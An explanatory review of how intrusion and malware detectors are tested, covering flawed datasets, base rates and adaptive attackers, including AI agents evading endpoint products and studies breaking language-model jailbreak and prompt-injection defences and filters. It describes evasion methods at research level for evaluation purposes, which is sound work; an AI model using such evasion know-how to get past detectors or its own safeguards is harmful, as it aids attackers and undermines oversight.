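*The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes the second round, which used a test bed that imitated a government site with hundreds of users on thousands of machines. The team launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types. Eight research sites took part, using three weeks of traffic for training and two for the test. The false alarm rate was low, at fewer than ten a day.

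McHugh objected in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that the evaluators had published little about how they validated their test data, and that some of their methods might have biased the results. The data-mining newsletter KDnuggets (2007) later summarised the dispute, saying that nobody had shown that the data looked like real traffic and that the simulated network was far quieter than a real medium-sized one. The low number of false alarms is therefore less impressive, because the same detector could raise 500 a day on a real network with 50 times as much traffic.

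*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) compared the simulated traffic with real traffic from a university department's server and found signs of artefacts, patterns that exist only because of how the data was produced. One involved the time-to-live counter, a number in every packet that each router along the way reduces by one. According to KDnuggets, all the malicious packets had a value of 126 or 253, while almost all the harmless ones had 127 or 254. Computers commonly start the counter at 128 or 255, so the attacks had presumably passed through one more router. A detector could pick out the attacks from this counter alone, even though it has nothing to do with attacking.

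Researchers kept using the data long after the criticism. The organisers of the KDD Cup, a 1999 data-mining contest, turned the recordings into a table with 41 features for each connection, which people could analyse without knowing much about networks. In *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, a doctoral thesis on network intrusion detection systems, Flood (2025) reports that researchers still use versions of the table, although many of the attacks target systems as old as Windows NT.

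### Detectors that learn the wrong thing

Attacks can also be easy to spot in newer artificial traffic. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined a two-hour recording of traffic from three PCs and nine smart devices during an infection by Mirai, malware that hijacks such devices. The recording's makers had used it to test Kitsune, a detector that calculates 115 features for each packet and feeds them to a set of small neural networks.

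Arp's team compared Kitsune with a rule that raises an alarm when the number of packets in a ten-second window falls outside the normal range. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The recorded attack, Mirai, had caused a huge jump in traffic, and all the harmless activity seemed to stop when it began. On a real network, Mirai would probably account for a tiny share of the packets, and the counting rule might well miss it. Kitsune might do better there, but we can't tell from this recording.

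Malware datasets have similar problems. Researchers often get harmless Android apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores, because each kind is easiest to find there. Arp and colleagues trained two detectors on such a mixture, then repeated the experiment with both kinds of app from Google Play. Recall fell from 96% to 85% for Drebin, a well-known detector, and from 88% to 73% for the other. In the mixed data, the web address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart. Drebin's accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten in every 11 apps were harmless.

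Flood looked systematically for such faults in network datasets, which usually consist of flows (summaries of individual connections). In CTU-13, a popular dataset of botnet activity, 99.9% of the flows in one class of malicious traffic were malformed. In one case study, a detector's accuracy fell by more than 90% once Flood accounted for minor artefacts. Another dataset, Bot-IoT, has about 72 million flows, of which only roughly 1,000 are harmless, so a program that labelled every flow malicious would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

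### Wrong labels in CICIDS2017

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity created CICIDS2017 to replace outdated datasets. The institute recorded five days of simulated office activity and attacks, which produced about 2.8 million network flows. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (November 2026) still described it as one of the most used benchmarks in the field.

Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, went back to the raw recordings and found several kinds of error:

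- The dataset's makers had labelled every flow between an attacking machine and its victim during a set period as an attack, without checking that an attack took place. Of 1,507 flows labelled as password guessing against a website, 151 remained after the team repaired the flows and set aside those in which the attacker sent no data.
- The program that divided the traffic into flows ended each connection when one side said it had finished, although both sides have to do so. The leftover packets became separate, meaningless flows with the same label as the original. They made up 25.9% of the dataset.
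- One attack tool was supposed to tie up a web server by holding connections open, but it asked the server to close them.

The team trained the same type of detector on the original and corrected data, then measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. On botnet traffic, F1 rose from 0.60 with the original data to 0.99 with the corrected data. In the original data, about two-thirds of infected machines' attempts to contact their controller had failed, and the detector had learned to treat failed connections as the sign of a botnet. Overall accuracy was 0.99 both before and after the corrections, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

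These errors lowered the detector's score, so wrong labels do not always raise it. A near-perfect score on the corrected data still does not mean that the detector would do well elsewhere, because it was trained and tested on attacks from the same tools, in the same simulated office, in the same week.

Many of the flows were also copies of each other. Engelen and colleagues counted 159,023 port scans in their corrected version. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels from the corrected data, which left only 7,695 port scans. Port scans are naturally repetitive, so the copies need not be mistakes. But if researchers split the flows at random into training and test sets, nearly every port scan in the test set will have a copy in the training set, and a detector can score well by memorising them.

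Other teams have found more errors. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, examined CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* describes duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order, and mislabelled attacks. A detector that catches an attack labelled as harmless is penalised for a false alarm.

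### Training on the future

Even with perfect labels, splitting a dataset randomly into training and test sets can give a detector information it could not have had in real use. If the dataset covers 2014 to 2018, the detector trains on some malware from 2018 and is then tested on malware from 2014. Malware comes in families of related programs, so training on one member of a family makes the others much easier to recognise.

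Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that such mistakes had inflated published F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware detection. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version also called *TESSERACT*, tested two detectors on 259,230 apps, about 10% of them malicious. When the team split the apps randomly into training and test sets, Drebin had an F1 of 0.85 and DeepDrebin, a neural network using the same features, had 0.84. When the team trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next four years, the scores fell to 0.47 and 0.36.

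Much of that decline comes from concept drift, the change over time in malicious and harmless activity that makes a trained model less accurate. Kan's team left the detectors unchanged for four years, so a vendor that retrained its model every week would probably see a much smaller decline. *EMBER2024* tested a detector over a shorter period. The detector was trained on 52 weeks of files and tested on the following 12 weeks, where it caught 94.5% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. The paper concluded that the detector handled new versions of known families well but entirely new families less well.

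Kan and colleagues set three rules for a fair test:

1. Every file in the training data must be older than every file in the test.
2. The malicious and harmless files in each part of the test must come from the same period. Otherwise, a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by noticing functions that Android introduced only recently.
3. The share of malware in the test must be close to its share in actual use.

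They also divide the test into periods, such as months, and score each one separately, which is more informative than an average. In an invented example, one detector starts with an F1 of 0.9 and falls steadily to 0.3 over a year, while another stays at 0.6. Both average 0.6, but a company that can retrain its detector every month should choose the first.

### Twenty attacks in a million events

The third rule guards against what psychologists call the base-rate fallacy, which the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson described in intrusion detection in 1999. People who see a low false positive rate tend to assume that most alarms are real, and forget how many harmless events there are.

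Suppose a network produces a million events a day, 20 of them malicious, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It raises 18 correct alarms (0.9 × 20) and about 1,000 false ones (0.001 × 999,980). Fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct, whereas about 99.9% would be correct on a dataset that is half malicious.

| | Real network | Half-malicious dataset |
|---|---|---|
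| Events | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Malicious events | 20 | 500,000 |
| Correct alarms | 18 | 450,000 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | 500 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 99.9% |

In general, if *p* is the share of events that are malicious, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is tiny, precision depends largely on the false positive rate. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would increase precision on the real network only from 1.8% to 2.0%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0018%, or one false alarm per 55,000 harmless events. At five minutes per alarm, the original detector would give analysts about 85 hours of work a day.

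Many products group related alarms into incidents, which reduces the work but does not necessarily improve precision. If the 18 correct alarms formed two incidents and the 1,000 false ones formed 100, about 2% of the incidents would be real.

Kan and colleagues showed this effect with real data by training the Drebin detector on a dataset that was 90% malware. Its F1 score was 0.39 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.80 when 90% were. Recall stayed about the same, so the detector was no better at finding malware in the test with the higher score.

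The right share of malware for a test depends on where the detector will run. Estimates for Android apps range from about 6% to 16%, and Kan's team cites evidence that malicious files are the majority in some records of program downloads. If testers don't know where the detector will run, it is better to report recall and the false positive rate separately, so that buyers can put their own share of malware into the formula.

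### Why the faults are so common

Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. Every paper made at least three of the mistakes. In 90% of them, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem. In 73%, the model had some information it would not normally have in use, such as data from the future. More than half relied at least partly on laboratory tests without discussing the practical limits.

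Arp's team selected the papers itself, and some covered other subjects, such as identifying a program's author, so these percentages are not precise estimates for attack detectors. But when the team contacted 135 of the researchers who wrote the papers, 49 replied, and all of them agreed that their paper might have at least one of the faults.

Carelessness is part of the explanation, but Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in 2010 that intrusion detection also differs from the tasks at which machine learning does well. A wrong book recommendation does little harm, whereas a missed intrusion can be disastrous and each false alarm takes up an analyst's time. Many network detectors look for unusual activity, which is often harmless. Traffic also varies so much that it is hard to define normal activity even on one network.

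What counts as normal traffic varies between networks. A nightly transfer of large files may be routine at a hospital and alarming at a law firm. NIST's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2003), a bulletin from the US standards institute, warned that a detector may have a different false positive rate on every network because "there is no such thing as a standard network". Relabelling CICIDS2017, which simulates an office network, would not make its traffic resemble a hospital's.

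### What newer datasets repair

*EMBER2024* fixes several of these faults. It contains 3.2 million dated files in six formats, and its test period comes after its training period. It excludes near-duplicates from the same week, though a file could still have a close relative in another week. It also includes a challenge set of malicious files that every antivirus product at first missed.

They measured performance with a summary of precision and recall across all possible thresholds, on which 1 is perfect. Their detector scored 0.997 on the ordinary test and 0.57 when they replaced the test's malicious files with the challenge set. Part of that decline is another base-rate effect, since half of the files in the ordinary test were malicious, compared with 2% in the second test. But the detector scored 0.90 against new malware families in a test where fewer than 1% of the files were malicious,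 so most of the decline came from the challenge files being much harder to detect.

Half of the files in the main dataset are still malicious by design, as in Oak Ridge's trial. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector's precision is about 99% on the ordinary test but would be about 9% if one file in 1,000 were malicious.

The labels still come from antivirus products. A file counts as malicious if at least five unrelated products flag it, and as harmless if none does after at least 30 days. Malware that evades every product for longer than that enters the dataset as harmless, and if a new detector catches it, the correct detection is counted as a false alarm. The dataset also excludes files flagged by only a few products, which are presumably among the hardest to classify. Arp and colleagues advise against removing uncertain cases from a test, because a detector in use has to classify them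 too.

Tests of language models on security-operations tasks can have the same problem with base rates. In SIR-Bench, 60% of the cases were real incidents. Suppose that in a working security centre only one alert in 100 is real. If the agent performed as well there as on the benchmark, it would pass on about 97 real incidents and 2,630 false alarms out of 10,000 alerts, so fewer than 4% of the cases it passed on would be real. Analysts would have over 7,000 fewer alerts to read, but the agent would miss about three real incidents. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how serious the missed incidents are.

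### Can a flawed dataset still rank detectors?

Many researchers use a public dataset to compare detectors rather than to predict how well a detector will work on a particular network. A flawed dataset might still be good enough for comparison if every detector faces the same flaws. Creating new test data takes a lot of work. NIST estimated that preparing a single attack script for a test took one person about a week, and it recommended that researchers share more data.

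The argument holds only when a fault affects all the detectors about equally. In Arp's experiment with Android apps, both detectors did worse once all the apps came from Google Play, but Drebin stayed well ahead. In other cases, one detector benefits more from the fault. Drebin and DeepDrebin almost tied with a random split, but Drebin led by 0.11 when Kan's team trained them only on older apps.

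Shared data can also lead a whole field to the same mistake. Flood describes stide, a detector from the late 1990s that looked for unfamiliar sequences of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. Researchers agreed that it had to examine at least six calls at a time, but nobody could explain why. Later work traced the number to the test datasets, where the shortest sequence that would reveal an intrusion happened to be six calls long.

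Researchers must also use the same data for their scores to be comparable. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that papers used different versions of CICIDS2017, and some left out whole types of attack. Small differences in scores mean little when labels are wrong. If 1% of labels are wrong, a detector that scores 99.5% must have reproduced some of the errors.

Rankings become less reliable as a dataset ages, because researchers learn what works on it and design their detectors accordingly. (Language-model agents can have a similar advantage if they have trained on a benchmark's published solutions.) Arp and colleagues therefore recommend also testing on more recent data.

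Researchers can check a ranking of detectors by training them on one dataset and testing them on another. If the order stays the same, it is less likely to depend on a fault in either dataset. The datasets should have different origins. CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor would make a poor pair because their makers used the same faulty program to divide the traffic into flows.

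## How can a detector be measured against an attacker who adapts?

The attacks in public datasets and most product tests don't change in response to the detector. A determined attacker whose file is blocked changes it and tries again. To measure how well a detector copes with such an attacker, testers have to do the same. They specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker may change, then count the attacks the detector still catches. This count can overstate the detector's performance, because a more skilful team with the same resources might have got more attacks through. Even so, it is often far lower than the detector's score on unaltered attacks.

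### Setting the attacker's limits

Researchers call these decisions a threat model, and each of them can change the result. A test might count an attack as successful when a file gets past one scanner, or only when the file runs and gives the attacker control of the machine. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied Magika, a learned model that helps Gmail identify an attachment's file type and send it to the right malware scanner. The researchers could fool Magika 90% of the time by changing 13 bytes of a file. Getting malware through Gmail was harder because they also had to get around several other checks, and they demonstrated it with one PDF.

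The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. An attacker may have a full copy of the model, may be able to submit inputs and read the model's scores, or may see only its verdicts. Attackers can have a full copy even when the model is used in a commercial service. Gmail, for example, was running the same version of Magika that Google had published.

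The permitted changes are those that leave the attack working. The budget limits how much of a file the attacker may alter, or how many tries, hours or dollars the attacker may use. Without these details, a recall of 60% under attack can't be interpreted. It could mean that a novice beat the detector 40% of the time within an hour, or that experts with a full copy of the model did so after a year.

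### Recall under a budget

Let *b* be the attacker's budget. Recall under budget *b* is the share of attacks that the detector still catches after the attacker has picked the best permitted change that the budget allows:

*R*(*b*) = (1/*n*) × Σ min *D*(*x*′)

*n* is the number of attacks in the test, and the sum runs over all of them. For each attack, *x*′ is any working version that the attacker can reach within the budget, including the unaltered one. *D*(*x*′) is 1 if the detector catches that version and 0 if it doesn't, so the minimum is 0 if any version gets through. *R*(*b*) never rises as the budget grows, because a larger budget still allows every version that a smaller one does.

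*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of this kind to compare 30 machine-learning detectors of Windows malware. The attacker's budget is the number of bytes inserted, removed or replaced, and the attacks range from a few bytes to megabytes. The robustness score is the area under the curve of recall plotted against budget.

Testers also have to say whether they measure recall over all the malicious files or only those the detector caught before the attack. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 unaltered malicious files, and attackers then get 450 of those 900 past it. Recall under attack is 45% of all the files or 50% of those caught at first, and either figure is useful. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) counts only items that a tool judged correctly before the attack, so that the tool's existing mistakes aren't counted as the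 attacker's successes.

A finite amount of testing can only give an upper bound on *R*(*b*), the detector's true recall under budget *b*. If testers get 300 of 1,000 files past a detector, its recall on those files is at most 70%, because some of the other 700 may have an untried version that would also get through. A better team with the same budget might get 600 files through, which would lower the limit to 40%. Nasr and colleagues point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the most a good defence can achieve in a test is to withstand a serious attempt to break it.

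A mathematical guarantee can provide a lower bound on a detector's performance against an adaptive attacker. Some of the detectors in EXE-Bench cut a file into chunks, classify each chunk, and go with the majority. If 80 of 100 chunks are classified as malicious and an attacker can alter only ten, at least 70 will still be classified as malicious, and the detector will catch the file. However, such guarantees cover only small changes, and malware authors can rewrite the whole program.

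### Fourteen tries

Even a good detector can do badly against an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose a detector has a 95% chance of catching each variant of a malicious file, independently of the others. An attacker who makes 14 variants has about an even chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%). With 50 variants, the chance is about 92%. If the detector caught 99% of variants, an attacker with 50 variants would still have a 39% chance of getting at least one through.

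Real variants are not independent, because they all descend from the same file. If the detector recognises something that the attacker never changes, it will catch the fiftieth variant as easily as the first. Two detectors might each catch 95% of variants in an ordinary test. Detector A misses a random 5% of the variants of every file, while detector B catches every variant of 95% of the files and no variant of the rest. After 50 tries per file, A's recall is 8% and B's is still 95%.

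An attacker who learns from each failure will choose better variants than chance would produce, and once one variant gets through, close copies of it probably will too. So testers can't work out a detector's recall under attack from its ordinary score.

### Defences that passed their makers' tests

Much of the evidence on adaptive attacks comes from image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with small changes to a picture. Researchers have proposed many defences, which others have usually broken. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) circumvented seven of the nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Several of these defences made the model's gradient hard to calculate. The gradient tells an attacker which small change would affect the output most, so attacks that relied on it failed, and the model looked robust until someone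 found another way to search for effective changes.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, and by 2020 nearly all did, but it didn't help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 recent defences and circumvented every one, although almost all had passed an adaptive test by their own makers. Many of the makers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr's team read each paper, studied the code and attacked where they guessed the defence was weak. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones each defence had already withstood.

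*The Attacker Moves Second* repeated the exercise on 12 defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user talks a model into breaking its rules, and others to stop prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defences. One defence let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark but 96% of the tailored ones.

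Four of the defences were filters that classify text as safe or unsafe, so they were the most similar to malware detectors. The team's automated search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. But the search could read the filters' confidence scores, and the team deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. The results therefore show what a well-equipped attacker can do, but they don't show how many resources a typical attack needs.

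They also don't carry over directly to malware. An attacker can reword a hidden instruction in many ways without breaking it, but a careless change to a program can stop it from running.

### Altered malware has to work

A test that ignores this will count broken files as successful attacks. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four conditions for a fair attack on real objects such as programs:

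1. The attacker uses only changes that are technically possible.
2. The altered program still does what the original did, which testers check with a set of automated tests.
3. It looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
4. It survives ordinary clean-up, such as a tool that strips out unused code.

The team then met these conditions with an automated attack on Drebin, the Android malware detector, using about 170,000 apps. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. Before the attack, Drebin caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, or 90%. For every app that the team's software could process without crashing, the attack produced a version that Drebin missed, typically within minutes. A hardened version of Drebin caught only 69% of the malicious apps before the attack and did no better against it, though it forced the attacker to make more changes.

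Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started each altered app on a simulated phone, which shows that the app runs but not that every malicious function still works. They relied on how they had built the changes to preserve those functions. They also split their data at random instead of by date, to rule out concept drift as an explanation for the failures.

The second condition can change a score considerably. *LLMalMorph* (2025) used a language model to rewrite the source code of four malicious programs. Antivirus tools detected over 72% of the variants less often than the originals, and at least 66% of these evasive variants still worked, so up to about a third of them may have been useless to an attacker. If testers get 300 of 1,000 files past a detector but 100 of those no longer run, the attacks have lowered recall to 80%. Counting the broken files as successful evasions would wrongly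 put it at 70%.

### Learned models against commercial products

Learned models can also be harder to evade than conventional products. In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) compared two learned models with four commercial antivirus products not marketed as mainly machine learning. They made up to ten randomly chosen changes to each of 1,000 malicious files without affecting what the program did. Of the files each detector had originally caught, 3 and 20 got past the two learned models, while between 130 and 783 got past each commercial product.

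After three or four changes, further changes did not help the attacker evade the learned models, much as with detector B. But more and more files got past the commercial products as changes were added. Fleshman and colleagues think the learned models used evidence from throughout a file, whereas a signature may depend on a few bytes.

The comparison somewhat favors the learned models. They wrongly flagged 8% and 9% of harmless files, compared with 0.6% to 6.6% for the products, and a detector that flags more files is harder to evade. The team had also switched off any of the products' cloud features that might upload its files. The simulated attacker chose changes blindly instead of targeting any model's weak points.

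The team also compressed the programs with a common tool. The learned models still caught over 90% of the malware, but they wrongly flagged 25% and 32% of the harmless files. When the team hid malicious code inside harmless programs, the learned models did little better than before the code was added, while one commercial product improved by 22 percentage points. The learned models did poorly because their training data had included too few such files. A model that the team then trained on such files recognised them with 98% accuracy.

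In EXE-Bench, Ponte and colleagues used attacks that do search for weak points. They found that most deep networks that read a file's raw bytes were fragile against attack or deteriorated over time. Models that used features chosen by experts generally held up better. One of Fleshman's two models was also a deep network that read raw bytes, so its near-perfect result against blind changes is weak evidence of how it would do against a careful attacker.

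### When the attacker is an AI

Recent results cast doubt on the 2020 conclusion by Tramèr and colleagues that nobody could automate adaptive attacks because each defence needed its own. If that were still true, thorough tests would be slow and expensive. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues asked AI agents to break published defences for image classifiers. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those in real research code, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents invented attack algorithms against language models that beat more than 30 existing methods. *Claudini* proposes making such automated research the minimum standard for testing a defence.

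In late 2025, people were still better than automated search at finding attacks that worked. On a selected set of cases in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a contest with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a group that size produces far more ideas than one search program, but it suggests that testers shouldn't rely on automation alone.

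The most direct evidence about commercial detectors comes from *BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, November 2026), which tested whether AI agents could get remote-control programs running on Windows machines protected by one of six endpoint products. The products stopped the unaltered programs in 15 of 18 combinations of program and product (83%). Five small, cheap AI models then had up to ten rounds per run, with feedback after every failure, and the products stopped only 19 of their 90 runs (21%). The best model succeeded in 17 of its 18 runs, and 13 of those took only one round and 8 to 16 minutes.

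Bitdefender's product did best, stopping 10 of 15 runs. One of those runs lasted 25 seconds, apparently because the AI model refused the task, and under AMTSO's rule for agent security products, Bitdefender would get no credit for that. Such results are only upper bounds on how well a product protects against real attackers. One of the three unaltered programs had got past Bitdefender's product, and a real attacker would have used it, but two AI models used up all ten rounds without getting their own version of that program through.

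Some features of the test favoured the agents. Yuan's team gave them a guide to known techniques and counted a run as successful even if the product raised an alarm, as long as it did not stop the program. In a company whose analysts respond promptly to alarms, some of those 71 attacks might have failed. The team also found that detailed feedback helped the agents improve, but a bare pass or fail did not. A vendor could therefore hinder attackers by making its product reveal less about why it blocked something, though legitimate customers would lose that information too.

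AI attackers can also be too easy to detect. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI agent attacked simulated networks while another AI defended them. The attacker was told to be stealthy but made so much noise that the defender noticed it easily. The test therefore probably overstates how well the defender would do against a quieter intruder.

### Replaying a whole intrusion

An attacker can adapt at every step of an intrusion, not only when preparing a file. Testers imitate these steps through attack emulation, but scripting an emulation by hand takes weeks. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States have built a system called Aloha to speed this up, according to Axios' *National labs are quietly making breakthroughs in AI-powered cyber defense*. An analyst describes an attack in plain language, Anthropic's Claude turns the description into a sequence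 of actions, and Caldera, a tool from MITRE, carries them out on a test network. If one action fails, Aloha can adjust the next. The analyst can then change the defences and run the attack again.

Such a system might take a different route against each product. An adaptive test keeps the attacker and its goal, knowledge and budget the same for every product, though a traditional laboratory would consider the differing attacks unfair. Forcing the attacker to take a longer route is useful, and a fixed script would not show whether a product does this. Since the AI may also behave differently from run to run, testers need several runs per product and a log of every action.

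### What should testers report?

A single figure for recall under attack doesn't show the attacker's budget. A curve or short table of recall at several budgets shows how quickly recall falls as the budget grows. These results are invented.

| Attacker's budget per file | Detector C | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 98% | 92% |
| 10 tries | 60% | 85% |
| 100 tries | 15% | 70% |

A company that mainly faces mass-produced malware might choose C, while one that expects criminals to target it should choose D. For the comparison to be fair, both detectors must have similar false positive rates, since a detector that flagged everything would resist every attack. Ponte's team therefore set most of its detectors to a false positive rate of 1%.

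Researchers most often measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries made to the detector. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) shows why that isn't enough. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit its solution. The third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. Criminals in a hurry might well prefer the faster method, even though it took more queries. Of 88 research papers on attacks against machine learning, only three gave a cost in money, and none of those figures included the cost of people's work.

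The number of bytes changed is an even weaker measure of cost. Nobody would notice the changes by looking at a malicious program, as they might with a picture, so an attacker can often change 1,000 bytes as easily as ten. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this in their Gmail study and use bytes mainly to compare defences. BypassGym is more informative for a buyer because it gives the time and the amount of AI text processing for each run. Testers could convert both into dollars and add the wages of anyone who helped.

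### Do real attackers go to this trouble?

Apruzzese and colleagues object that much of this research tests for attacks that hardly anyone carries out. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case in which an attacker had used gradients. They also obtained about 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and others used tricks that criminals had known for decades. Real systems also have several layers. Facebook's spam defences, for example, block many attacks before they reach its most sophisticated models, and the spammer may never learn which layer stopped the attack.

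The objection is even stronger for network detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot see such a detector's internals or easily query it. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviewed documented cases of evasion and found that attackers typically began by securing a source of feedback that let them query the model as often as they liked. Testers who give the attacker a full copy of the model, or unlimited queries to a detector that outsiders cannot reach, will overstate the danger to most customers.

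But an attacker can adapt without gradients. The agents in BypassGym worked by trial and error, as criminals always have, and a criminal can buy an endpoint product and practise on it at home. The main constraint has been the skilled labour each new attempt requires, which AI is making cheaper. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, note that a conventional automated attack runs the same way on every machine, so one signature can stop it everywhere. Defenders lose that advantage against an AI agent that adapts at each step.

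In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, probably backed by the Chinese state, using the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. Google has documented malware that uses the company's Gemini model to rewrite its own code to try to avoid detection. Both cases show that attackers are willing to use AI in this way, but neither shows how often such attempts succeed against a good detector.

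The invented table shows how cheaper attempts would affect recall. Suppose a criminal will spend $100 on each file and each try costs $10 in labour. The criminal gets ten tries, and detector C's recall is 60%. If AI cuts the cost to $1, the same money buys 100 tries, and C's recall falls to 15% while D's falls only to 70%. A company that had bought C and dismissed the bottom row as unrealistic would now miss 85% of these files instead of 40%. Testers should therefore date their cost estimates and include budgets somewhat larger than today's attackers usually spend.

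### Letting the defender answer

Vendors also adapt their detectors. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticises earlier reviews for ignoring that modern models keep changing. An attack designed for one version of a model may fail against the next. BypassGym did not test this kind of adaptation because its software restored each machine to the same clean state before every attempt. In everyday use, a vendor might notice nine failed attempts from one machine and block the tenth.

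A fairer test would run in rounds. The attackers use up their budget, the vendor gets a set time to update the detector, and the attackers start again with a fresh budget. Suppose that 50 tries per file reduce a detector's recall from 95% to 40%. The vendor retrains the model, which now catches 99% of the variants that got through, but when the attackers get another 50 tries per file, recall falls to 45%. The retraining has mostly taught the model to recognise the old variants. Testers should report recall both on the old variants and after the new attack, and check that the update hasn't raised the false positive rate.

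Google, for example, trained versions of its Magika model on files with 5, 10 or 15 altered bytes. Each version resisted changes up to roughly the size it had trained on, but larger changes succeeded almost every time. Training on 10-byte changes also reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training on 15-byte changes reduced it to below 90%. The team then tried scrambling each file's contents with a secret key before the model read them. Against that version, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. An attacker who obtained both the key and the model could still beat it, so a buyer needs results for both kinds of attacker.

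The rules for updates should also match what a vendor would see in practice. The vendor learns nothing before the real attack if attackers practise on a disconnected copy of the product, but it may be able to respond within hours if every attempt goes through its cloud. Even that is slow compared with the best model in BypassGym, which often needed 15 minutes or less, so testers should record how many attacks get through before each update arrives.

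### Does publishing a test help attackers?

A published description of how testers beat a detector may save a criminal weeks of work, and an AI agent can now turn such a description into working code. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues accept that others could misuse their attacks, but argue that secrecy would be more dangerous because people would go on relying on defences that don't work.

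Researchers have made different choices about disclosing attacks and sharing the code. Tramèr's team contacted the makers of all 13 defences before submitting its paper, then released the code for every attack. This was reasonable because the defences were research prototypes that hardly anyone depended on. Pierazzi's team, whose software altered real malware, shared it only with other researchers. In the Gmail study, Google deployed the new defence before the paper came out. The team released the defence code but not the attack code, though universities can request it.

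The Gmail approach seems the best model for testing commercial products. Testers can publish the threat model, the number of tries, the costs and the recall curve without publishing any working variants, and can give vendors time to repair their products before publication. Vendors would still see the method before the next test, but that matters less than it does with a fixed set of files, because the attackers will make new variants for whatever detector the vendor submits.

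## What do benchmarks of AI penetration testers measure?

Benchmarks of AI penetration testers mostly measure whether an AI can reach one set goal, such as reading a secret file or taking control of a network. The newest models do this very reliably, even on a simulated network with strong security controls. But penetration-testing customers want a list of their system's weaknesses with few omissions or mistakes, and hardly any benchmarks measure how well an AI produces one.

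### From puzzles to networks

The simplest benchmarks come from capture-the-flag contests, in which people solve security puzzles to find a secret string called a flag. In one puzzle from 2023, a small program treats whatever the player types as the location of the code to run next. To get the flag, the player has to find and enter the location of the code that prints it. An AI agent passes if it submits the right flag. NYU CTF Bench, a widely used set, contains about 200 puzzles from contests held between 2017 and 2023.

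The puzzle's author chooses the target and plants a weakness in it. Nobody defends the target, and the agent doesn't have to write a report. Happe and Cito (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* that many puzzles also involve forensics or reverse engineering, which working penetration testers seldom do. They counted only 19 web penetration-testing tasks in the NYU set.

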